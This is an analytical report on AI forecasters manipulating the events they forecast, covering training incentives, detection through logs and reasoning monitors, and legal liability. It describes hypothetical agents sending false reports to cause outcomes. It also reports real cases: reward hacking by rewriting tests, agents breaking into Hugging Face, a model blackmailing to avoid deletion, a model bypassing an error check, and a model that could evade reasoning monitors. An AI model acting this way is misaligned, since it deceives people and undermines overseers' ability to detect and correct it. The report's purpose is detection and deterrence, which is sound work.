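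Some of the questions resemble bets that people have rigged. One is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be 84 or 85°F, which is similar to the bets linked to the suspected tampering with French weather sensors. Another, from the daily benchmark that Han and colleagues use for testing, is which words Google will use on its next earnings call, much like the bets that Brian Armstrong settled.

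The models in FutureWorld could not influence the outcomes they forecast, because their only tool was a search engine and the system stored their forecasts until the answers came in. Training therefore could not reward them for influencing outcomes.

If people did read the forecasts, training could reward influence that nobody intended. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, after an AI predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed policy. When it always predicted two boxes, people changed their behaviour and its accuracy rose, whereas its accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Training that system on its results would have strengthened the two-box prediction, although nothing in the system was aiming to change people's behaviour.

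The motive to change outcomes also depends on what the training program compares each forecast with. Suppose the harbour office posts one of a model's four forecasts for the ferry, higher than the other three, and some passengers take their time because of it. The program then scores all four against the sailing that the posted forecast changed. The other three forecasts work like the market price in a baseline-relative score. So at slopes below one half, a forecaster that can affect the sailing only by publishing earns no reward for exaggerating, even though the formula is the plain Brier score.

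Other methods lack this protection. ReMax, which worked best for Turtel and colleagues, compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of with other answers to the same question. If it were used on live, published forecasts, it would reward the model for any score gained by making the ferry more predictable, and the model would drift towards exaggerated forecasts.

### Training agents that can act

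An agent that can do more than search the web could earn a much larger reward by interfering with the outcome. Suppose the ferry has a 5% chance of being cancelled. In three of its four attempts, the agent forecasts 5%. In the fourth, it reports a false fault to the harbour office and forecasts 99%. If the office cancels the sailing, the first three attempts each get a penalty of 0.90 and the fourth gets almost none. The fourth attempt beats the group's average by 0.68, while an honest forecaster would gain or lose a few hundredths on most questions. Training reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt, including the false report, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to make a false report on the next ferry question.

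The comparison encourages an agent to cause surprises, as a baseline-relative score does. Here training reinforces the interference directly, so it can produce this behavior without first creating a motive.

However, training can only reinforce what the agent tries. FutureWorld's pace is 500 questions a day with four attempts at each, so a model that tried to interfere with the outcome in one attempt out of 10,000 would do so about once every five days, and most of those attempts would probably fail. A learner that acted at random might never discover how to interfere, but a language model already knows what a harbour master does and how to write to one, so its first attempt need not be random.

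An agent could also gain by delaying the answer. About 36% of FutureWorld's questions had no answer available at the scheduled check, and Han and colleagues left them out of training. An agent that expected a bad score could therefore avoid it if it were able to delay an announcement by a day.

None of these projects combined live questions, training on the score and tools that can affect events. Afifi and colleagues gave their agent several tools but asked it only about the past, while Han and colleagues used live questions and allowed only searching. But the projects have been moving closer to the combination. Turtel and colleagues gave their model fixed headlines in 2025, and by 2026 Han and colleagues were training models that searched for evidence on future events. Afifi and colleagues suggest letting agents run their own statistical models in an isolated sandbox, which should not let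 them contact a harbour office.

### Selecting between models

Choosing between models can reward influence even when the training of each model doesn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in small artificial environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

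In one environment, the learner guesses two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, that guess lowers the expected squared error in the next round by 1. A learner that considers only the current round has no reason to make it.

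In the other environment, the learner plays a game against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. The learner is instructed to count only the current reward, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to guess above 0.5 and cooperate. Each learner's reward stayed the same, but the outer loop kept the learners that had made their future rounds easier, because those had the best results.

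More frequent replacement made the problem worse, and it occurred even when the outer loop measured only one round at a time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the outer loop measures it. The same correlation led Q-learning, a standard learning method, to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer loop.

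Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service that learned to predict which articles users would click on. Users came to like what the service showed them, and those who disliked it left. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, those with the outer loop caused more of this change than equally accurate learners without it.

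Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. Suppose a company runs a predictor in each of eight harbours and regularly replaces the worst ones with copies of the best. A predictor that gradually made its harbour's passengers more predictable would score better and be more likely to be copied. If the company moved the predictors to a different harbour every day, the benefit would go to whichever predictor came next. In the guessing and cooperation environments, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop, except that small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

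Context swapping deals with benefits that arrive later. It would do little about a forecast that changes the event it predicts, because the predictor gets that benefit before it is moved to another context.

Noise also makes small improvements in score hard to select for. At a slope of 0.2, the best exaggeration of the ferry forecast improved the expected Brier score by 0.0007. If two predictors' scores on a question typically differ by 0.1 for other reasons, their averages over 500 questions will differ by about 0.0045 through luck. An improvement of 0.0007 would take about 82,000 questions to stand out clearly, or more than five months at 500 a day. Selection is much more likely to favour an agent that occasionally causes a 5% event, because the reward for doing so is over a thousand times larger.

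Later papers have discussed the problem more than they have tested it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on self-fulfilling AI forecasts, and Xu et al. list feedback between published forecasts and outcomes as a subject for future work. Han and colleagues discuss market prices and delayed answers as limitations, but not influence on events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the point about selection by proposing a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own published forecasts but is not rewarded or selected for those effects by any training signal.

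### Whether a rewarded system pursues its reward

Most forecasters trained on outcomes have learned only from resolved questions. If one of them later received live questions and an email account, its training would contain no examples of interfering with an outcome for it to repeat. Whether it would interfere anyway depends on what reward does to a system, which is disputed.

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever reasoning and behaviour came before it, and that there is no general reason to expect a trained system to want reward. Afifi and colleagues' agent fits this description. Training made it search less and finish more often, and those habits explain its behaviour without any desire for a high score. On this view, a forecaster trained on resolved questions has learned to look up past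 delays and weigh evidence, and it will probably go on doing that when it gets an email account. It would then differ from the deckhand, who wanted the payout.

The opposing argument starts from the same mechanism. If reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to a high score, it can also strengthen reasoning about the score, such as working out how the scoring program will judge an answer and tailoring the answer to it. On resolved questions, a model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to score well will behave almost identically, so a developer can't tell from the rewards which of the two the training has produced.

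Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. AI companies and outside researchers reported that models sometimes earned high scores in unintended ways, especially on programming tasks. Some models rewrote a test instead of fixing the program it checked, or looked for the expected answers and copied them. In some experiments, models that learned such shortcuts on one set of tasks also tried them on others, and some began to behave badly in ways unrelated to any score.

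Much of this is compatible with Turner's account. The shortcuts earned rewards, so training strengthened them, as it would any other successful behaviour. But their spread to new tasks matters for forecasting, whether we call it a goal or a habit. A model that generally looks for the easiest way to a good score could recognise that delaying a ferry is one, even if no ferry question in its training gave it the chance.

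A model could also pick up such a habit before it is trained to forecast. Turtel and colleagues started from a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Many capable language models now go through that kind of training, and researchers found most of the shortcuts there. Checking that a forecaster has seen only resolved questions therefore covers only the last stage of its training.

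However, sending a false report to a harbour office is very different from taking a programming shortcut. It takes more steps, its effect is less certain, and it involves plain deception, which developers also train their models to avoid. The models in those experiments mostly moved between similar tasks, with a test or a grading program to exploit. The evidence makes it plausible that some forecasters would interfere given the chance, but gives little idea how many would, or how often.

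Instructions can make the dispute irrelevant by giving a model a reason to change outcomes, whatever motives its training left it with. The prompt that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses to test its models explains the Brier score and ends with the line "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE." The instruction is harmless in that test because the models only read news summaries and answer. If a developer gave the same instruction to an agent with an email account, interfering with the ferry would be one way to follow it. A more cautious instruction would remove that reason to interfere.

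### Observed cases

A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers posted since June 2025 found no forecaster trained on outcomes that had changed an event it was forecasting. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, and a company that noticed such a case in its own product might not publish it. The closest case it found was the experiment with the boxes, where the AI's predictions changed people's choices, but that AI hadn't learned from outcomes.

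This is weak evidence that such forecasters leave events alone. Those trained on resolved questions could not interfere during training, and those in FutureWorld had no readers or tools. The published tests measure accuracy, calibration and sometimes profit, all of which would improve if a forecaster changed an event to fit its forecast.

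## Detection: telling influence from good forecasting

In the condition for when manipulation pays, the deckhand faced a 10% chance that the company would find out. This is his detectability, the chance that someone notices an act of influence and attributes it to the person or system behind it. For example, if the captain has a 50% chance of noticing that loading was unusually slow, and an inquiry then has a 20% chance of tracing the delay to the deckhand's bet, his detectability is 10%.

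Improving only one of these steps may not be enough. A camera on the ramp might make the captain certain to notice, but detectability would then rise only to 20%, because someone also has to find the contracts and show that the dawdling was deliberate. With the earlier numbers, the plan stays profitable until detectability reaches 27.5%. Spotify noticed the fake streams of "Earrings" and deleted them, but the press reports don't mention any proof of who ran the bots.

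### What gives a bettor away

In the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026, six newly created Polymarket wallets bought contracts on a strike, some for as little as 10 cents, and made about $1.2 million. Mitts and Ofir describe one account in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The warning signs were a new account, a large bet on an unlikely result and very good timing.

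ACDC looked for the same signs across all of Polymarket. It counted a bet as a longshot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of 66,425 such bets, 14% won. In military and defence markets, 52% won, although at those prices no more than 35% should have. In the twelve hours before these markets closed, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour intervals. Late longshots normally lose, because an event that hasn't happened yet becomes less likely as the deadline approaches.

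Bettors can have a high win rate without inside knowledge. Polymarket's prices understated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election, so many longshots on him won. ACDC therefore also checked whether the wins were concentrated in a few wallets. In markets decided by the voting public, 11% of wallets won at least 90% of their longshots. Most of these were probably lucky, since a wallet with a single winning bet has a perfect record. In markets decided by institutions such as armies and central banks, 18% of wallets did, and the extra seven points are harder to explain by luck.

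Tracing money can connect wallets that look separate. In a follow-up report, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective identified 152 wallets that specialised in one or two types of market, including military ones, and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. More than half had made their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. The group traced money into and out of these wallets, but could not identify the owners where the money passed through wallets that pool many users' funds. It also found that professional traders and bots copied these wallets' bets. A cluster of accounts betting the same way may therefore be one insider and unrelated traders copying that insider.

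All of these signs point to someone who knew what was coming, but a soldier who has heard about a raid could leave the same signs as a deckhand who plans to delay a ferry. The price reversal that Dai and colleagues found after Bitcoin contracts settled is more specific evidence of influence, because it results from pushing the price.

### From an anomaly to proof

Investigators of stock trading usually compare suspicious trades with normal trading in similar companies, or in the same stock during a quiet period. Ledgerwood and colleagues, economists at a consulting firm, explain why this is rarely possible for event contracts. A Super Bowl contract has rough equivalents in other betting markets, but a contract on whether the United States will acquire part of Greenland in 2026 has practically none. Many contracts also settle within weeks or months, before much trading data has built up.

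The suspects also change with every contract. At almost any company, the likely insiders are the chief executive, finance chief and lawyers. For an event contract, they could be a referee, a ship's engineer or a celebrity's assistant. Ledgerwood and colleagues return to their example of a basketball player who deliberately scores too few points. It would be hard to prove that he missed on purpose, and harder still if he never traded and a third party who had bet on the result secretly paid him.

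Complaints from losing bettors help detect manipulation, but Ledgerwood and colleagues expect many false alarms from those who think any result they lost on was rigged. They also ask how the CFTC or an exchange could police a basketball game or an election over which it has no authority. An exchange can examine every bet but may have no right to question the players.

Mitts and Ofir's screen of Polymarket bets found a large anomaly, but it is far from proof. They examined more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 and scored pairs of wallets and markets on five signals: the size of the bet compared with other people's, its size compared with the wallet's usual bets, profit, timing before the event, and whether the wallet bet in one direction. They scored pairs because an insider may know about only one event. The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The trader made a profit in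 69.9% of them, more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce in their test.

The prices the flagged traders paid explain most of their high win rate. According to Macey and Enriques, these traders held the winning side in 75.03% of the pairs that had resolved, while the prices implied 74.35%. People who buy favourites at 74 cents should win about 74% of the time, so around 0.7 percentage points remain unexplained. Profit is also one of the five signals used to flag traders, so the screen will tend to pick out winners, including lucky ones.

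Pairs with the highest suspicion scores made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while pairs with lower scores made $52.8 million less, a difference the average doesn't show. The top pairs probably had some advantage, but it could include faster analysis of public news as well as stolen secrets. In their summary, Mitts and Ofir call their estimate of $143 million in anomalous profit almost certainly a lower bound. In the paper, according to Macey and Enriques, they do not claim that the figure measures profits from insider trading or sets a minimum for them. Another team, using stricter criteria on the same platform, identified 967 likely insider accounts out of about 1.72 million.

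Macey and Enriques conclude that a public ledger makes it easy to spot a strange wallet, but that investigators can't tell from the ledger who owns the wallet, where the owner's information came from, or whether using that information broke a duty. To prove outcome manipulation, investigators would also have to show that the owner changed the event. The deckhand raised the chance of a late departure from 30% to 90%, so if the ferry leaves late, there is a one in three chance that it would have left late without him.

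### The same signals for a predictor

A predictor rewarded for its accuracy has no account or position for an exchange to examine. Investigators can look for the warning signs of a new account and a large bet only if the predictor or its owner trades. Even then, an agent that trades all day in hundreds of markets stands out less than a wallet used for a single weekend.

A forecast far from the market price is the closest equivalent to a longshot bet. If an agent is rewarded relative to a baseline and sometimes causes events that the market prices at 5 cents, its record will contain an unusual number of bold forecasts that came true. An investigator could count these the way ACDC counted winning longshots. But an agent scored only on accuracy can gain just as much by making sure that an expected event happens, such as the ferry sailing, and nobody would investigate that.

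A forecast that jumps shortly before an event is poor evidence of influence, because good forecasters also update when news arrives. The order of an agent's actions and forecasts may be better evidence. If its forecast of a cancellation rises from 5% to 99% a minute after it messages the harbour office, and before anyone has announced a fault, someone should read the message to check whether the agent tried to cause the cancellation.

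A developer knows where copies of its model are running, so investigators can link them without a money trail. Similar forecasts from different companies' models are not evidence of collusion, because such models often agree anyway. A reversal after settlement can appear when the outcome is a price or a count of streams, which keeps changing after the deadline, but not when it is a single event such as a ferry cancellation.

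Influence is hardest to detect when it produces a record that looks like skill. Suppose an agent tries to bring about 100 events, with a 99% chance of success each time, and forecasts 99% for each. About 99 of them will happen, so an auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will find the agent almost perfectly calibrated. The newspaper's AI in the bank-run example would pass the same audit with any of its self-consistent forecasts. A developer would probably advertise such a record, although it would attract attention if a bettor had it.

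Investigators can learn more if they sort the questions by how easily someone could influence them. ACDC used markets decided by the voting public as a baseline for markets decided by a few officials. An AI developer could likewise check whether its agent beats the market on song charts and press statements but not on earthquakes. That pattern could also have an innocent cause, since the web contains more useful clues about songs than about earthquakes, so the comparison mainly helps the developer decide which logs to read first.

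### Logs, written reasoning and reruns

Investigators of a rigged bet usually have to infer what happened from the movement of money. With an AI agent, they may have a record of what it did, because the developer can store every search, command and message. Reading such logs in bulk is feasible. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 logs from its safety tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages.

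Logs only help if someone connects them to the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the attack and contacted the FBI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had earlier documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some cases tried to hide what they had done. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't edit it.

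Outsiders usually can't see these records. On July 28, 2026, METR set out what access independent investigators might require. In The Decoder's summary, they should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. That search could show whether a forecaster learned to interfere with events, which nobody can settle about a human suspect. Investigators could look for training attempts in which the agent contacted someone who controlled the event and then received a good score. If there were many, training had probably taught it to interfere.

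Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An agent might write that a late departure would make its forecast come true, which would be evidence of motive that a careful bettor never leaves. But the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that separate evidence is needed to show that a model's reasoning is readable, that it reflects the model's internal computation, and that it can be used to catch bad behaviour.

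In a study of three open models, researchers tested monitors on two tasks. In a task about security flaws, they found internal signals that influenced the models' behaviour, but a monitor given the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common label. In a task where a hint from an authority could sway the models' factual answers, a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed, but the researchers did not find a compact mechanism behind the change in seven analyses of the models' internal workings. So a monitor can sometimes detect a behaviour without anyone understanding its cause, and can miss one even when researchers have found internal signals that influence it.

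Evidence from the AI companies is mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the company calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model could evade monitoring of its reasoning under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests that told it to try. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also warns that such results can prove less when a model is aware that it is being tested.

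Outsiders may not see a forecaster's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's reasoning models give users only summaries, and that current evidence does not establish that written reasoning is faithful. Comparing companies is also difficult. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of faithfulness but run and report them differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically. A confession in the written reasoning would be a strong reason to investigate a forecaster, but a harmless-looking explanation is only weak evidence that it didn't influence the outcome.

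An investigator can test such an explanation by rerunning the model. Nobody can replay the deckhand's Friday morning without his contracts to see whether he still dawdles, but something close to this is possible with an agent. Suppose the agent wrote to the harbour master about a fault. The investigator reruns the same situation many times, leaving the scoring instruction out of half the runs. If the agent writes just as often without the instruction, the score probably wasn't the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, describes one such experiment on a model that resorted to blackmail when it faced deletion. Removing a line of the prompt that told the model to consider its own ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

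Investigators can also question fresh copies of a model. The essay describes a study in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic error check to a program. The program already had so many errors that the check blocked the model's work, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. When the researchers asked fresh copies what someone else should do in that position, they never said to leave the errors alone, so confusion about the task probably wasn't the cause. The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests it was avoiding work. But it showed no sign of hiding what it had done, and the researchers admit they could easily be wrong about that.

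These methods have limits that matter for forecasting. The essay points out that many motives can produce the same behaviour, and it lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. An exact rerun also needs the original files and conversation, and the harbour master may not reply the same way twice. If an agent interferes only once in 10,000 tries, investigators need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

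### Withholding half the forecasts

A predictor that only publishes forecasts leaves almost nothing to investigate, because it influences outcomes through what its readers do. Suppose a posted forecast raises the chance of a late ferry from 60% to 65%, and the ferry is late. The chance that the forecast made the difference is 5 out of 65, or about 8%. That is too low to attribute one late ferry to the forecast, but an experiment can measure the effect over many sailings.

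The harbour office can use the random halves suggested earlier for measuring the influence slope. The predictor has to forecast every sailing before the office tosses a coin to decide whether to post the forecast. The two halves should then differ, on average, only in whether passengers saw the forecast.

A simple count of late ferries could miss the forecasts' influence, because high forecasts may make delays more likely and low ones may make them less likely, so the two effects could cancel out. The office can avoid this by wording each question so that the forecast is above a reference, such as the route's usual rate. If 40% of sailings are usually late and the forecast is a 20% chance of delay, the office records it as an 80% chance of leaving on time, against a usual 60%. Any pull towards the forecast then makes the recorded outcome more frequent.

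The number of sailings needed in each half is approximately

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *p* is the event's probability and *d* is the shift that the office wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if posting has no effect the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the shift is real the test will find it four times out of five. For a shift of 5 points around 50%, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 questions in each half. The table gives other sizes, with the time needed to collect both halves at the 500 questions a day that Han and colleagues used in training and for a harbour with 20 sailings a day.

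| Shift to detect, around 50% | Questions in each half | At 500 questions a day | At 20 sailings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 6 days | 5 months |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 6 weeks | nearly 3 years |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 5 months | nearly 11 years |

Most real shifts may be near the bottom of the table. If the influence slope is 0.2 and the forecast is 10 points above the chance the event would otherwise have had, posting it raises that chance by only 2 points. A 5-point shift would require raising the slope to 0.5 or the gap to 25 points.

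Part of the difference between events is predictable, and removing it reduces the number of questions the test needs. If the questions have market prices, the experimenter can record each price before the coin toss and subtract it from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average squared remainder is the market's Brier score. With the score of 0.176 that Tao and colleagues measured, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,100 questions in each half instead of 1,570. Tests on unlikely events also need fewer questions. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 in each half.

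The test suits short, frequent questions for which one organisation controls publication, such as ferry delays or missed hospital appointments. It can't work for a presidential election because each one is unique, a problem that also affects Ledgerwood and colleagues' trading benchmarks. Withholding forecasts would sometimes be wrong, for example if it meant holding back half of all storm warnings. A developer that can run the test also gets a set of forecasts that nobody read, which it could use for scoring.

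Leaks shrink the difference the experiment measures. If half the passengers get the withheld forecast anyway by asking the same model on their phones, the difference halves and the experiment needs four times as many sailings, about 6,270 in each group. Habits can also shrink the difference, because passengers who have learned from a month of posted forecasts that the Friday ferry runs late may also turn up late on Fridays when the office posts nothing.

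A positive result doesn't show that the predictor exaggerated, because an honest forecast can also move an event. The office would look for exaggeration by comparing the posted forecasts with what happened. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.2, the predictor posted 63.3% and the ferry was late 60.7% of the time. The office would need about 2,600 sailings with posted forecasts to detect that gap. An ordinary bias would produce the same gap, but that gap should remain when the predictor can tell that nobody will see its forecasts, whereas a gap that comes from gaining by influence should disappear.

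Withholding a forecast also doesn't stop an agent that has already written to the crew. The developer would have to choose at random which questions the agent works on at all, and rare interference would be hard to detect that way. Suppose the agent raises a 5% event to 99% on one question in a hundred. The average rate then rises by less than a point, and the experiment needs about 9,200 questions in each half to detect the change. Reading the agent's messages on 300 randomly chosen questions would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once, provided that the reader recognises the message as interference.

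## Legal deterrence: who can be punished when a predictor interferes

Catching the deckhand would deter nobody if he kept his winnings and his job. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment times its size, so the 10% chance of losing $20,000 in the ferry example should deter him no more than a 1% chance of losing $200,000, at least if he cares only about his expected loss.

The threat of punishment only deters someone who knows the rule, can foresee the penalty and has something to lose. Even people don't always meet the first two conditions. Neumeister (2026) reports that Kalshi fined and suspended Laurie Buckhout, a candidate for Congress in North Carolina, over bets she now calls a "dumb mistake". If she hadn't thought about a fine beforehand, the threat of one can't have deterred her.

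### What American law forbids

The main federal rule is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted under section 6(c) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs derivatives. The rule's text, in FindLaw's *Prohibition on the employment, or attempted employment, of manipulative and deceptive devices*, bars "any person" from "intentionally or recklessly" using a manipulative scheme, making a misleading statement about an important fact, engaging in a practice that works as a fraud, or passing on false market reports. The act must be connected with a commodity sale, a futures contract or a swap. The CFTC considers event contracts to be swaps, a type of derivative, but courts disagree about whether bets on sport are swaps.

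When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it said it does not have to prove that a price moved or that anyone relied on the deception. It must prove at least recklessness, meaning conduct so careless that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of what they were doing. Negligence and honest mistakes don't violate the rule, and silence is not deceptive unless the trader had a duty to speak.

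That makes it hard to bring a case against the deckhand. He buys his contracts and dawdles at the ramp, but he doesn't lie to other traders. To punish him under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would have to argue that the dawdling itself was a manipulative scheme.

The closest precedent is the CFTC's case against George Santos, its first for manipulation in a prediction market. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes how he first bought contracts that paid if he attended the speech. He then asked his followers on X which suit to wear, and sold at a profit when the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later began buying contracts that paid if he stayed away. Those rose when he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he sold them too.

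Santos made his money by moving the price with misleading posts, so most of the case concerns price manipulation. But the CFTC also relied on his ability to influence the event. Akin Gump infers that traders could be liable if they bet on an event they can influence and then use that influence, as the deckhand did. Santos settled, so no court has ruled on that theory.

Under the CFTC's terms, George Santos gave up about $17,570 in profits, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. Ignoring the ban and legal costs, a trader expecting those terms would profit on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 50%. Kalshi then banned Santos for life and fined him $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. If that fine comes on top of the CFTC's terms, the break-even chance of getting caught falls to about one in six.

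Kalshi could act under its own rule, which is much broader than the CFTC's. The rule forbids trading by anyone with any influence on the event, "no matter the scale", whether or not they use that influence. Kalshi had already fined two election candidates $2,246 and $6,229 under this rule for trading on their own candidacies, and suspended each for five years.

The U.S. Code's *Bribery in sporting contests* (2024) also makes it a federal crime to knowingly take part in a scheme to influence a sports contest by bribery. Prosecutors usually add a charge of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property.

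| Rule | Conduct it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulation or deception connected with a swap, future or commodity sale | Intent or recklessness |
| Sports-bribery statute | Influencing a sporting contest by bribery | Knowledge of the scheme's purpose |
| Wire fraud | Cheating someone out of money or property by electronic means | Intent to defraud |
| Kalshi's influence rule | Trading on an event that the trader can influence | None |

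If the deckhand bribed a colleague to look away, he wouldn't break the sports-bribery law, because a ferry departure isn't a sporting contest. A basketball player who missed shots to win his own bet wouldn't break it either if no one had bribed him.

### People who have been punished for changing outcomes

The clearest concluded case is that of Jalen Smith, a trainer from North Carolina who recruited college basketball players to underperform and bet against their teams. A federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison, according to KSL's *Fixer in lucrative NCAA basketball betting scheme sentenced to 6 years* (2026). He must also pay $1.1 million to cover the betting platforms' losses. The scheme involved nearly 30 games, and players typically received between $10,000 and $30,000 a game. Smith pleaded guilty to a gun charge as well as bribery and wire fraud, so part of the prison sentence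 may be for the gun charge.

At the lenient end of the scale, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Short, a former New Orleans guard, got one day in prison and two years of supervised release for bribery in sporting contests. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the maximum for that offence as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A player would greatly overestimate Short's punishment from the maximum, but might think the risk worth taking if he remembered only the sentence.

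Bettors can go to prison for profiting from a rigged performance even if they didn't bribe anyone themselves. Timothy McCormack bet on professional basketball players who had allegedly agreed to underperform, and was sentenced to two years, according to The Pulse of NH's *1st defendant sentenced in NBA gambling scheme gets 2 years in prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for at least 41 months, InGame reports.

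The prediction-market prosecutions of April and May 2026 are for insider trading, not outcome manipulation. In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army sergeant, with trading on classified information about the operation to remove Nicolás Maduro. In May, they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who had allegedly seen the company's "Year in Search" rankings before their release. Spagnuolo could have won his bets without changing any of the rankings. Macey and Enriques describe a similar case in Israel, where prosecutors in February charged a reservist and a civilian over bets based on classified plans. The prosecutors used security, bribery and obstruction offences instead of financial law.

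Legal theories about stolen information don't apply to the deckhand's case. Macey and Enriques point out that someone who controls an event may have stolen nothing, since a candidate's plans, for example, are her own. They consider her bet more troubling than one based on stolen information because it can change what she does.

British law deals with him more directly. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes it a crime to cheat at gambling, including by interfering with an event on which people bet. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and prosecutors don't have to show that the cheat won anything. In 2011, a London court jailed three Pakistani cricketers for conspiring to cheat at gambling and to accept corrupt payments. They had planned to bowl illegal deliveries at agreed moments.

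### Who answers for an agent

A court cannot jail an AI system, and the system has no money of its own to pay a fine. The "any person" in Rule 180.1 can be a company but not software. Any penalty therefore has to fall on the developer that trained the model, the deployer that runs it as a service, or the user who gives it instructions.

A user who holds 10,000 contracts and tells an agent to report a false fault to the harbour office is the easiest of these to punish, because the user intends the deception and the agent is only the means. The user may be liable even if the agent refuses, since the rule also bans attempts. In 2011, the CFTC gave the example of a supervisor who tries to get a subordinate to make a false statement. The rule covers the supervisor even though the subordinate refuses.

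Suppose instead that the user asked only for an accurate forecast and the agent sent the false report without being told to. No person intended the false report, and whether anyone was reckless depends on what they knew. The first such report would probably look like an accident or, at worst, negligence, and Rule 180.1 covers neither. If the deployer then finds the false report in the log and leaves the agent's email account open, a second incident would look much more like recklessness.

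This gives a company a reason not to read its logs, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as reckless too. When the CFTC was writing the rule, a trade association told it that a recklessness standard should impose extra duties of care on firms that use automated trading. That was only the association's opinion, and elsewhere in the document that records it, the CFTC stated that the rule created no new duties of "inquiry, diligence, or disclosure".

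A developer may also hold no contracts. If its agent's only reward is a score, the agent has no stake in the market, and a false report to the harbour office might have no connection with any swap. The fake election polls of 2026 raised a similar problem, since their author had apparently placed no bets on those races. The Los Angeles mayor's campaign called for the prosecution of "bad faith attempts to influence elections", but Boise State Public Radio reported no charges, and neither the CFTC nor the Department of Justice answered its questions. A false report can still break other laws, depending on who receives it and what happens next.

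The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to find a person with the necessary intent. OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible, so it is difficult to argue that anyone there meant them to break in. Carelessness would be easier to argue, but it is mostly a matter for civil courts, where victims can sue without proving intent.

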